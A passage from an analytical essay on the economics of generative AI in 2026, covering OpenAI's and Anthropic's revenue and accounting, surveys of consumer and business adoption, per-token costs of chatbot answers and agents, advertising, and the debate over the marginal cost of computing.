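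OpenAI's figures have caused more confusion, with $40 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion all in circulation. The $40 billion is four times its third-quarter revenue. Friar's $50 billion implies that OpenAI was earning about $4.2 billion a month when she spoke, compared with an average of $3.3 billion over the quarter. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, describes the $50 billion as a downward revision from $70 billion and attributes the revision partly to accounting.

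A simpler explanation is that the $70 billion was a forecast. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), published on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports Brockman's remarks. Yicai had reported in October that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of 2026. A company can be at $50 billion in the autumn and still hope to reach $70 billion by December, so neither figure needs to have been revised. The forecast was ambitious, since OpenAI would need monthly revenue of about $5.8 billion to meet it.

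Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through partners differently, which affects comparisons of their revenue. If an insurer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $16, about the average fee in 2025, Anthropic records $100 in revenue and $16 as a marketing cost. OpenAI records only its own share of what customers pay through a partner. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to 金融界. Anthropic replied that it sets the price and delivers the service, so standard accounting rules require it to record the full amount.

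If cloud companies still handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales and keep 16 per cent of those sales, leaving out their fees would lower its third-quarter revenue by only about $1.3 billion, to $15.7 billion, which would still be well ahead of OpenAI's.

The method could matter more for OpenAI's split between consumers and enterprise customers. Nearly all of its sales through partners are presumably to organisations, and OpenAI's revenue excludes part of what those customers pay. If OpenAI used Anthropic's method, its enterprise share would be higher, and enterprise customers might have overtaken consumers earlier in the year.

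### The two companies together

Combining the accounts gives a rough estimate of how much consumers and businesses spend. The table's revenue figures for OpenAI's first two quarters are based on the growth rates Friar gave and the 18 per cent second-quarter growth reported by 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. The table also assumes that subscriptions made up 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in every quarter. The lower figure for the consumer share assumes that employers paid for all of Anthropic's subscriptions, and the higher assumes that consumers did.

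| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue | Consumer share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 33% to 42% |
| April to June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 23% to 36% |
| July to September | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion | 19% to 32% |

In the third quarter, consumers spent an estimated $5 billion to $8.6 billion with the two companies, and enterprise customers $18 billion to $22 billion. The estimate treats all of Anthropic's usage-based revenue as enterprise revenue, so the consumer figure leaves out some spending by individuals. It also uses each company's own accounting. Neither problem is large enough to put consumers ahead.

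In the first quarter, businesses already paid AI companies more than consumers did, although consumers still supplied most of OpenAI's revenue. Much of the later shift toward business customers came from Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI in the second quarter. OpenAI's consumer revenue rose by almost half between the first and third quarters, but enterprise spending grew several times as fast.

### Google, Microsoft and the Chinese developers

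These totals leave out some very large sellers, whose revenue is harder to divide. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and Google also builds Gemini into its search engine, Chrome browser and Android phones. Most people pay nothing for these, but Google can earn advertising revenue from them. Google also includes Gemini in Workspace, the email and office programs it sells to employers. A school that pays for Workspace gets email, file storage and Gemini on one bill, with no obvious way to tell how much of it is for AI.

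Microsoft sells its own Copilot seats as well as access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. A hospital that uses an OpenAI model through Azure pays Microsoft, and only part of the money reaches OpenAI's accounts. Friar said the contract with Microsoft had limited OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies, and she wanted many more agreements with such companies in 2027. If she gets them, OpenAI's enterprise share will probably rise, partly because existing customers will find it easier to buy.

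Some of the leading Chinese developers are exceptions of a different kind. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so companies can use them heavily while paying the developer little or nothing. For example, the American firm Fireworks runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 for its own customers, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Moonshot's revenue would therefore be a poor guide to how many people use its models or products built on them.

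Counting tokens instead of dollars would not solve this, because a cheap model can process far more text than an expensive one and still bring in less revenue. Sacra notes that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, ranked OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-5.6 Luna third by tokens in one week of August 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens do not translate directly into users or spending.

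### Paying first and paying most

Businesses and developers were the first to pay OpenAI, but consumers became its largest source of revenue at some point between February 2023 and early 2026. Enterprise customers narrowly regained the lead in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's accounts alone would therefore make generative AI look like mainly a consumer business in early 2026, but not in 2021 or late 2026.

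Businesses have been Anthropic's largest source of revenue since at least 2025, when usage-based sales made up 83 per cent of the total. As with OpenAI's early API, this partly reflects what the company chose to sell. OpenAI's recent accounts are better evidence of demand, because the company had strong reasons to sell to consumers and more than a billion of them, yet it now earns at least as much from businesses.

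## Who uses generative AI at home and at work

More than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing for it, so OpenAI's revenue is a poor guide to who uses it. Surveys are a better guide, but published US adoption rates in 2026 ranged from about 20 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Most of these rates could be roughly right, because they measure different things.

### What individuals report

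The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI since August 2024, questioning about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 online every three months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* shows that 61.8 per cent used it for any purpose in May 2026, up from 44.6 per cent in August 2024. Over the same period, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* shows a rise from 33.3 to 45.2 per cent in the share of employed adults who used it for their jobs. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* shows that 54.8 per cent of all adults used it outside work in May 2026.

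People with jobs answered one question about using generative AI for work and another about using it outside work. Everyone else answered a single question about whether they used it at all. None of the questions set a minimum amount of use, so someone who had used ChatGPT only once could reasonably answer yes or no.

The 45.2 per cent rate for use at work is a share of people with jobs, while the overall and outside-work rates are shares of all adults. The difference between those last two rates shows that 7 per cent of adults, or about one user in nine, use generative AI only for their jobs. If roughly three quarters of adults in this age group have jobs, about 34 per cent of all adults use it at work, and four in five of those also use it outside work. In 1984, by contrast, three times as many Americans used a computer at work as at home.

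The respondents are members of a panel, and the survey company Qualtrics pays them about $2 a survey. People who take paid online surveys may well be more comfortable with technology than the average American, so the researchers weight the answers to match government data on characteristics such as age, education and employment. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the results agree with government surveys on earnings and working from home, which the sample was not designed to match. The paper's estimate of ChatGPT use is close to one from a survey that contacted people at random addresses.

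Other surveys have still produced quite different numbers. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve asked about generative AI at work in its household survey for the first time, and one worker in four reported using it, according to The Washington Times (2026). Bick and colleagues' figure a month later was 41 per cent. The direction of change also differs between surveys. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one recent survey in which use at work fell and two in which it rose towards 50 per cent.

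Bick and colleagues' own early figures were also lower. Harvard Gazette (2024) reported that nearly 40 per cent of adults had used generative AI in August 2024 and that 28 per cent of workers used it at work. The current series is about five points higher for the same month, so comparing the original figures with the latest ones overstates the growth.

Many workers who use generative AI for their jobs do not use it every day. In November 2025, 41 per cent of workers used it for their jobs, but only 12 per cent had used it daily in the previous week, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note (Allen, 2026).

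Use at work is also widespread but thin. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that at least one worker in five uses AI in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but that for every task, fewer than 70 per cent of the workers who do it use AI. Among computer and information research scientists, 87 per cent use AI, compared with 5 per cent of animal caretakers.

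Some of the results in between are less predictable. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI in their jobs, but only 17 per cent of medical secretaries do. A standard forecast based on the secretaries' tasks would have put their use at 61 per cent. They write a great deal, but much of it concerns confidential records, which fits Karpathy's argument that privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes slow organisations down more than individuals.

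### Faster than the personal computer

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming also compared generative AI with earlier technologies, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. For generative AI, they chose the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. An earlier St. Louis Fed summary with the same title dates the personal computer from August 1981, when IBM released its PC, and the internet from April 1995, when the US government opened it fully to commercial traffic.

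After about two years, 45 per cent of people used generative AI. By comparison, about 20 per cent used the internet two years after its starting date, and 20 per cent used a personal computer after three years, the earliest point in the data. People adopted generative AI at work faster than they had adopted the personal computer there, and the gap was wider when use at home was included.

The starting dates are debatable. The Apple II went on sale four years before IBM's machine, and counting from then would make adoption of the personal computer look even slower. If we counted from the release of OpenAI's API in June 2020, generative AI would have taken about four years to reach 45 per cent, instead of two. But the API was not open to the general public at first, so November 2022 is the fairer date.

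A bigger problem is that the three technologies differed greatly in how much people had to spend to start using them. A family that wanted a computer in 1984 had to buy one, whereas most people who tried ChatGPT already had a phone or laptop and an internet connection, and they paid nothing for the chatbot. The speed of adoption is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT was very easy to get and useful enough to try, but much weaker evidence of what people would have paid for it.

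### What people type into ChatGPT

Surveys of this kind show how many people use AI at home and at work, but not how their use divides between the two. To measure that, Deming worked with researchers at OpenAI on a study of ChatGPT conversations, which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues published as *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). They drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. An AI model classified each message by topic and by whether it concerned work.

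The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. The number of work messages also grew rapidly, but non-work messages grew faster. Most of the change came from existing users, who sent a larger share of non-work messages, and only a little came from new users with different interests.

Nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Writing was the most common use at work, and computer programming made up a fairly small share of all conversations. People with more education and well-paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work.

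The study covered consumer accounts but not those bought by employers, so it understates how much of ChatGPT's total use is for work. It may also exaggerate the shift towards personal use. When a bank buys accounts for its programmers, their work messages move to those accounts and drop out of the sample, while their personal questions stay in it. In the data, these programmers look like existing users who have stopped using ChatGPT for work. Readers can't tell from the study how much of the shift came from such users.

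Some messages are also hard to classify from their text alone. A request for a polite note to say "I'll be half an hour late" could be for the user's manager or for a relative. Bick and colleagues found a related problem when they compared the study with their own survey. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing documents, although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations for which the standard government list includes that task. A lawyer who edits a contract is drafting a legal document, but a model without information about her occupation would classify the work as editing. This problem affects the comparison of occupations more than the split between work and private life.

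The 73 per cent that Chatterji and colleagues reported may no longer describe ChatGPT in late 2026, because they studied a year in which the use of AI at work grew slowly. Between August 2024 and May 2025, the share of workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose by less than two percentage points, while the share of adults who used it at all rose by seven. Over the following year, use at work rose by ten points and use outside work by nine.

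### What firms report and what they buy

The US Census Bureau surveys a large sample of American businesses about AI and receives about 20,000 replies every two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Some respondents did not think they produced goods or services. Others answered no but then said in interviews that they used AI for hiring or accounting, according to Census documents quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

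In November 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". The measured rate rose almost at once from about 10 to 17 per cent, as the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows. It was 19.8 per cent by early May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and just over 21 per cent for the second quarter as a whole, TechInformed reported.

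Among businesses with at least 250 employees, 37 per cent used AI, compared with less than 20 per cent of those with four or fewer. Between December and May the rate rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. These figures are evidence against Andreessen's claim that small bakeries are ahead of Fortune 500 companies, but they don't quite refute it, because a company with hundreds of staff has far more chances to find at least one use for AI than a bakery with four. Allen found that the smallest firms use AI more than their size alone would suggest.

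Ramp, which sells company cards and expense-management software, uses payment records rather than a survey to measure AI adoption among its customers. It counts how many of more than 85,000 American businesses pay for AI models, subscriptions or tokens by card or bill payment. In September 2026, 55.9 per cent of them did, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. Ramp counts a company with a single $20 subscription but misses companies whose staff all use free accounts, and it acknowledges that it probably also misses many businesses that get Gemini as part of Google Workspace.

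National statistical offices in Europe ask firms each year whether they use any of eight kinds of AI, including machine learning, speech recognition and image recognition. The 2025 survey covered about 157,000 firms in 32 countries, according to the St. Louis Fed. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reported that 20 per cent of EU firms with at least ten employees used at least one kind, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. The rate was 42 per cent in Denmark and 5.2 per cent in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Unlike the surveys of individuals, this one covers much more than generative AI, so a bottling plant that uses image recognition to spot cracked glass counts as an AI user even if nobody there has used a chatbot.

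### Why the rates are so far apart

| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as adoption | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | About 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 | Any use of generative AI | 61.8% of adults; 45.2% of workers for their jobs (May 2026) |
| U.S. Census Bureau | US businesses, most of them small | Any AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% of firms (early May 2026) |
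| Ramp | US businesses that use Ramp | Any payment for AI | 55.9% of firms (September 2026) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least ten employees | Any of eight kinds of AI | 20% of firms (2025) |

The rate of AI adoption depends heavily on whether one counts firms or the people who work in them. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American businesses but employ only 27 per cent of workers. Firms with 250 or more make up less than 1 per cent of businesses and employ 56 per cent of workers. If a town had nine shops with five workers each and a hospital with 455, and only the hospital used AI, 10 per cent of employers would use it, but 91 per cent of workers would have an employer that did.

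*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that, in Census Bureau data from around the end of 2025, 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when each firm was weighted by its number of employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found much higher weighted rates when it surveyed executives in November 2025. Allen reports that 78 per cent of the labour force worked for firms that used some form of AI, and 54 per cent for firms that used language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Executives may know more about their companies' plans than whoever fills in the Census form, but they may also feel some pressure to report that their companies use AI.

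Ramp's figure for the share of firms that pay for AI is more than twice the Census figure for the share that use it, even though paying firms should be a subset of users. Ramp's explanation is that the Census Bureau undercounts, and the jump in the Census figure after the change of wording suggests that Ramp was partly right. But the new wording closed only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from Ramp's customers, who chose a fairly new financial software company and are unlikely to be typical of American businesses. The Census figure is a better estimate for all firms, while Ramp's is useful for tracking changes in what its own customers buy.

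Survey wording also explains why official surveys showed European firms ahead of American ones in using AI until late 2025, even though American workers are more likely than European workers to use it in their jobs. The St. Louis Fed found that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose was, on average, five times the share using it in production, the only use the Census Bureau had asked about. If American firms followed the European pattern, 34 per cent of them would have been using AI in early 2025. The rate from the new Census question was only half that, perhaps because the European survey lists eight technologies, which reminds people of uses that one general question does not.

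Use by a firm's employees also differs from use by the firm. Animal caretakers have one of the lowest rates of AI use of any occupation, but a company of 250 of them would still have about 13 users on average. It is therefore very unlikely that a large firm has no employees who use AI, yet 63 per cent of large firms did not report using it. Some of the people who answered for those firms presumably did not know whether their colleagues used AI, and about one respondent in ten said they did not know at the end of 2025. Others may not have thought that an employee with a free ChatGPT account counted as the business using AI.

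### From a private account to a company contract

That employee may lead her company to become a customer. She opens a personal account, finds that it helps with her reports and shows two colleagues. Before long, half the department is pasting company documents into personal accounts. The company's IT manager may not like this, but banning AI would be unpopular and hard to enforce, so he buys company accounts with better security. For this reason, Anthropic regards individual users as a starting point for enterprise adoption. It has also warned that rivals with larger consumer products could win those users first.

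Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found substantial AI use at work without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. He doubts that hidden use still explains much of the gap between surveys of workers and surveys of firms, since so many executives now report that their firms use AI. Those reports are what one would expect whether companies bought what their staff were already using or executives made the decision themselves.

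The timing also supports this idea. At the start of 2025, about a third of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) reports that the share of businesses on Ramp paying for any AI had nearly doubled to 50.4 per cent by March 2026, which suggests that only about a quarter were paying at the start of 2025. Typical American firms were probably less likely to pay than Ramp's customers. Unless nearly all the workers who used AI worked for firms that paid, many must have been using free accounts or paying for their own.

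Programmers can bring AI into a company in a similar way, but they often bring a tool made for work. Individual programmers could buy GitHub Copilot before ChatGPT existed, and Okta, which sells software that manages employees' logins, considers Copilot the first mainstream success of generative AI inside companies. A programmer who wants her employer to buy such a tool can show her manager the code it wrote, which is easier to judge than a claim that ChatGPT improves her emails.

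Anthropic's success with Claude suggests that a company can win business customers without attracting many consumers. The research firm Emarketer expected 5.4 per cent of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 27.4 per cent for Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet in August 2026, 43.8 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 39.8 per cent paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

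VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic rose from less than 1 per cent of businesses in mid-2023 to overtake OpenAI in April 2026. Its biggest customers on Ramp were technology companies that spent heavily on the API. If household popularity determined what companies bought, OpenAI would be far ahead. Anthropic's warning about its rivals is reasonable, but so far they have not turned their much larger consumer products into a lead among Ramp's customers. Individual programmers may still have mattered a great deal to Anthropic, even though there are too few of them to have much effect on its share of all internet users.

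Bick and colleagues found that people whose job tasks are well suited to AI are also more likely to use it outside work. Few people choose a job based on how well AI can help with it, so this suggests that some learned to use AI at work and then began using it at home. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who become data analysts, for example, may also be more inclined to try new software in their own time.

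None of these surveys tracks whether workers' private use of generative AI led their employers to buy it, so we don't know how many company contracts began that way. "Business first" still misdescribes how people came to use the technology. Businesses were the first to buy it from OpenAI, but a large share of employees had already tried it by the time most companies were paying for any.

Spending on AI is also very uneven among businesses. Among the firms on Ramp that pay for AI, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, less than the monthly price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. The top 1 per cent spent about $9,570 per employee, though that figure is volatile (it was about $7,200 in August) and some of these firms may be start-ups with a handful of staff. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks that the top 1 per cent account for the vast majority of what AI companies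 earn from businesses. If he is right, enterprise revenue overtook consumer revenue mainly because a small number of firms found uses that no individual would pay for, while the typical employer spends about as much per employee as its employees might have spent themselves.

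## What each use costs the seller, and why free service is hard to sustain

Google and Facebook could serve everyone for free because one more search or visit cost them almost nothing. A chatbot's answer costs its seller more, because chips have to generate the text separately for each person who asks. The cost is tiny for a short question, but it rises with the length and difficulty of the work. Some jobs people now give AI take hundreds of times as much computing as a short question.

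### From a question to a bill

Suppose someone asks Claude how to get red wine out of a carpet. Software in a data centre splits her question into tokens and adds Anthropic's standing instructions and any earlier messages in the conversation. Say the total is 1,500 tokens. The chips can process all of these together, but must then run the model once for each token of the reply, which helps explain why sellers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. A reply of 375 words takes about 500 tokens.

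Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Sacra. A company that sent this question through the API would pay 0.3 cents for reading and 0.5 cents for writing, or 0.8 cents in total.

A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, writes out its working before it answers. This often improves the answer, but the customer pays for the working too. If the model wrote 5,000 tokens about carpet fibres and stain removers before giving the same advice, the price would rise to 5.8 cents.

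An agent can cost far more. The agent described earlier uses a million tokens over 50 steps. If it reads 19,000 tokens and writes 1,000 at each step, the task costs $2.40, or 300 times as much as the question about the carpet.

| Request | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price with Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,500 | 500 | 0.8 cents |
| The same answer after reasoning | 1,500 | 5,500 | 5.8 cents |
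| Agent task of 50 steps | 950,000 | 50,000 | $2.40 |

The token counts are examples, and real requests vary widely. Every price in the table would be twice as high with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and five times as high with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic sells for long and demanding projects. Anthropic charges less when a model rereads the same text, so the agent's $2.40 is probably a little high.

A person can type only a limited number of questions in a day, but agents can work unattended. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data, enough for 105,000 short answers about carpets. At Opus 5.5's prices, the tokens would have cost between $840 and $4,200, depending on how many the agents read and how many they wrote.

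These are prices, and the seller's own costs are probably lower. Anthropic spent about 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That includes training and research as well as inference, so serving customers must have cost less than 58 cents per dollar of revenue on average. If this holds for Sonnet 5.5, the short answer costs Anthropic less than half a cent.

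### The arithmetic of a free service

To see whether a seller can afford to give away uses that cost half a cent each, imagine a chatbot with 100 users, of whom 5 pay $20 a month and 95 pay nothing. The seller receives $100 a month. If we ignore the cost of serving the subscribers, the seller avoids a loss only if each free user costs, on average, no more than $100 divided by 95, or about $1.05 a month.

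At Sonnet 5.5's prices, $1.05 buys 131 short answers, or about four a day for a month. The same amount would buy only 18 answers with reasoning, and it would cover less than half the cost of one agent task. A seller can therefore afford to give most people a simple chatbot, but not agents.

Subscribers can be expensive too. One who pays $20 a month and runs 20 agent tasks at $2 each costs the seller $40. If one of the five subscribers does this and the other four cost nothing, the seller has $60 left for its free users, or 63 cents each. If three do it, they cost $120, more than the $100 that all five pay, so the seller loses money even before counting the cost of its free users.

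Sellers have some reason to expect this, because a flat fee appeals most to people who plan to use the product heavily. Someone with one question a week can stay on the free version, while a programmer who would otherwise spend $40 on tokens saves money by paying a flat $20.

Growth alone does not solve the problem. With 100 million users in the same proportions, the seller's revenue and loss would both be a million times larger. A web company could usually expect its cost per user to fall as it grew, because most of its costs stayed the same however many people visited.

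OpenAI has a larger share of paying users than this example assumes. If its 100 million subscribers each pay about $17 a month, their fees come to about $1.50 a month for each of the other 1.1 billion weekly ChatGPT users. But OpenAI also has to pay for the subscribers' own use, its staff and the training of new models.

Those other costs are large. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) uses leaked accounts, verified by the Financial Times, to report that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers, though the reported figures do not show how much of that payment was for free users.

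The cost of free use is also hard to see in Anthropic's accounts, which record it under sales and marketing, alongside the fees Anthropic pays to cloud companies. This choice affects how profitable its products look, but there is a case for it. A free user may later subscribe or recommend Claude to her employer, and Anthropic could have spent the same money on advertisements to reach her.

Suppose a company earns $100 and spends $30 on computing for paying customers and $20 on computing for free users. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what it sells, is 70 per cent if the $20 counts as marketing and 50 per cent if it doesn't. Its final profit is the same either way. The 70 per cent figure leaves out the free users, who account for 40 per cent of the computing bill, so someone who saw only that figure might think the company could serve everyone cheaply.

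### Limits, advertisements and meters

The simplest way to control these costs is to limit how much each person can use. If the subscriber in the example reached her limit after 10 of her $2 tasks, she would cost the seller no more than she paid. Anthropic also sells plans with higher limits than Claude Pro's for $100 and $200 a month.

A limit can also change while the monthly fee stays the same. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026, it mistakenly deducted too little from users' allowances. InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that OpenAI took about a week to fix the error. OpenAI then warned subscribers that their allowances would run out 40 per cent faster with the Astra model and 25 per cent faster with Sol. An allowance that had lasted ten hours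 would last about seven with Astra and eight with Sol.

Limits reduce the cost of free users but bring in no money from them. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August their annualised revenue was $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

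ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annualised $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, announced the figure just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). InternetUA reports that she warned she had extrapolated it from that one day, which implies daily revenue of about $8 million. Retailers spend unusually heavily on advertising on Cyber Monday, so the $2 billion figure is probably a better guide to an ordinary week.

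Spread over 1.1 billion free users, $2 billion a year in advertising revenue is about 15 cents per user a month, enough for about 19 short answers at Sonnet 5.5's prices. Even the Cyber Monday rate would bring in only 23 cents. Advertising covers part of the cost of light use but falls well short of the $1.05 in the example, and a single agent task would cost more than a year of one user's advertising revenue.

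Advertising revenue doubled in about three months, even without Cyber Monday, and may well keep growing if the advertisements work. A few agencies complained on LinkedIn in August that they were not seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). This is weak evidence that advertisers will leave, because so few agencies complained and the number of advertisers has since multiplied. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertisements, so its paying customers have to cover the full cost of serving its free users.

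Sellers increasingly charge the heaviest users for the amount of computing they use. The subscriber with 20 agent tasks would then pay at least the $40 that her tasks cost the seller. Anthropic's standard enterprise plan already charges for usage on top of its seat fee, and customers who run agents on Anthropic's infrastructure pay another 8 cents for each hour an agent is active.

OpenAI went further in December, when it offered California's public agencies ChatGPT Enterprise with no monthly fee per user and half-price usage, EconoTimes reported. An agency could give all its employees accounts and pay nothing for those who never used them. OpenAI would not lose money on heavy users as long as half price still covered its costs.

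Usage-based pricing shifts rising costs from the seller to the customer. Customers who pay a flat fee have no reason to look for a cheaper model until their subscription is up for renewal, but those who pay by the token can save money by moving one task at a time to a cheaper model. In June 2026 Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that AI companies faced an "existential" risk of businesses switching to cheaper models. He thought some open models were as good as the expensive ones.

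### Marginal cost or opportunity cost

The examples so far give each answer its own cost, but analysts disagree about whether it has one. In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued that reasoning models had changed the economics of technology: "Marginal costs now exist again." Internet companies had assumed that they would make money once they built a service and filled it with users. He thought this would no longer hold if models gave better answers by using more computing, because costs would rise with use.

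He presented this as the end of Aggregation Theory, Ben Thompson's account of how companies such as Google and Facebook became powerful. According to the theory, a company that can reach everyone at no extra cost wins by attracting the most users, because advertisers and suppliers then have to come to it.

Thompson replied in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* (April 2026) that O'Laughlin was right about scarcity but wrong about the kind of cost. A factory's marginal cost includes raw materials. An AI company has no raw materials, and the electricity its chips use costs much less than the chips themselves. Once it has the chips, it will run them all the time, so one more answer adds very little to its bills.

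In Thompson's view, the cost that matters is the opportunity cost of compute, the revenue a seller gives up when it uses scarce chips for one customer instead of another. Suppose free users want 20 million tokens at 3 a.m., when the seller's chips would otherwise be idle. Serving them costs almost nothing. If they want the same tokens at 11 a.m., when programmers are waiting to buy them at $10 per million, serving them costs $200 in lost sales, even if the seller's electricity bill is the same in both cases.

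Thompson's main example is Microsoft, which missed investors' expectations for Azure, its cloud business, early in 2026. Microsoft's finance chief said that Azure would have grown by more than 40 per cent if it had received all the AI chips that had recently come online. Microsoft had reserved many of them for its own research and for products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which its chief executive considered more profitable in the long run.

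The example shows that the opportunity cost is real, but not that consumers lose out because of it. Azure's and Copilot's customers are both mostly organisations, so Microsoft was choosing between two groups of enterprise customers.

OpenAI is a better test, because it has both a huge free service and a growing enterprise business. Thompson had long considered ChatGPT's popularity a great advantage, but he now thought it could be a burden until advertising paid for it, because OpenAI would be tempted to move computing from consumers to agents that companies would pay for. In December 2026, OpenAI reportedly told employees to focus on short-term revenue growth instead of adding users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026). This fits Thompson's argument, though a company preparing to sell shares might do the same even if it had spare chips.

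Thompson expects Meta to face less of this pressure. It has no enterprise or cloud business, so he concludes that serving consumers has no opportunity cost for it. This seems too strong, because Meta could use the same chips to improve its advertising systems or rent them to another company. Still, Meta already has an advertising business large enough to make money from free users, while OpenAI is only starting to build one.

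His argument favours whoever pays most for each unit of computing, which is not always a business. A person who pays $20 a month for Claude Pro and asks it 100 short questions in that month pays 20 cents for each answer, while an API customer would pay 0.8 cents. She pays 25 times as much per token, so a seller short of chips would want to keep her. But she has no reason to buy more. The seller can earn more from her only by persuading her to take a more expensive plan, while a company with more work for its agents will buy more tokens every month.

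### What the computing bills show

Anthropic's accounts provide some evidence on both views. The company publishes its "compute efficiency", which is its revenue divided by its spending on computing. Tully reported that in the last quarter of 2025 it had just under 70 cents of revenue for each dollar spent on computing. That figure had risen to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third.

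The spending includes training, which does not automatically grow when customers buy more tokens, so higher sales raise the ratio even if each token costs the same to produce. The rise therefore does not mean that answers became three times cheaper to produce, and the ratio can't be used as a profit margin.

According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed the fall in the ratio to the $5.0 billion it spent in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which it said costs "significantly more" than computing bought under multi-year contracts. That $5.0 billion was about half of its spending on computing. The ratio would have stayed at $2.08 if the short-term computing had cost about a third less.

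Thompson predicted in April that Anthropic would buy more computing from other companies at a high price. He was right, but the purchases also support O'Laughlin's view. If Anthropic rents more chips because customers want more tokens, those customers have added to its costs. This should probably count as a marginal cost, even though Anthropic pays it in large bills every few months rather than a fraction of a cent per answer.

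Anthropic's long-term contracts fit Thompson's description better. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure deals in the prospectus, of which 70 per cent by value cannot be cancelled. Anthropic has to pay for that capacity whether or not anyone uses it, so the cost of one more answer is the other work the chips could have done. If demand fell short, that cost might be zero.

Thompson and O'Laughlin therefore disagree largely because they consider different time spans. Thompson is right that serving one customer means turning away or delaying another when the number of chips is fixed, as it is over an afternoon. A company can buy more chips over a year to serve more people, but its costs then rise with use, as O'Laughlin said, so giving agents away is unattractive over either period.

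Thompson also expected Anthropic to cover its costs by charging more for Claude. The evidence is mixed. Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, so customers who want Anthropic's most capable models can pay more. But Anthropic cut prices and gave discounts in the third quarter, and Nolan suggests that competitors' lower prices may have forced some of those cuts.

### Falling prices and rising bills

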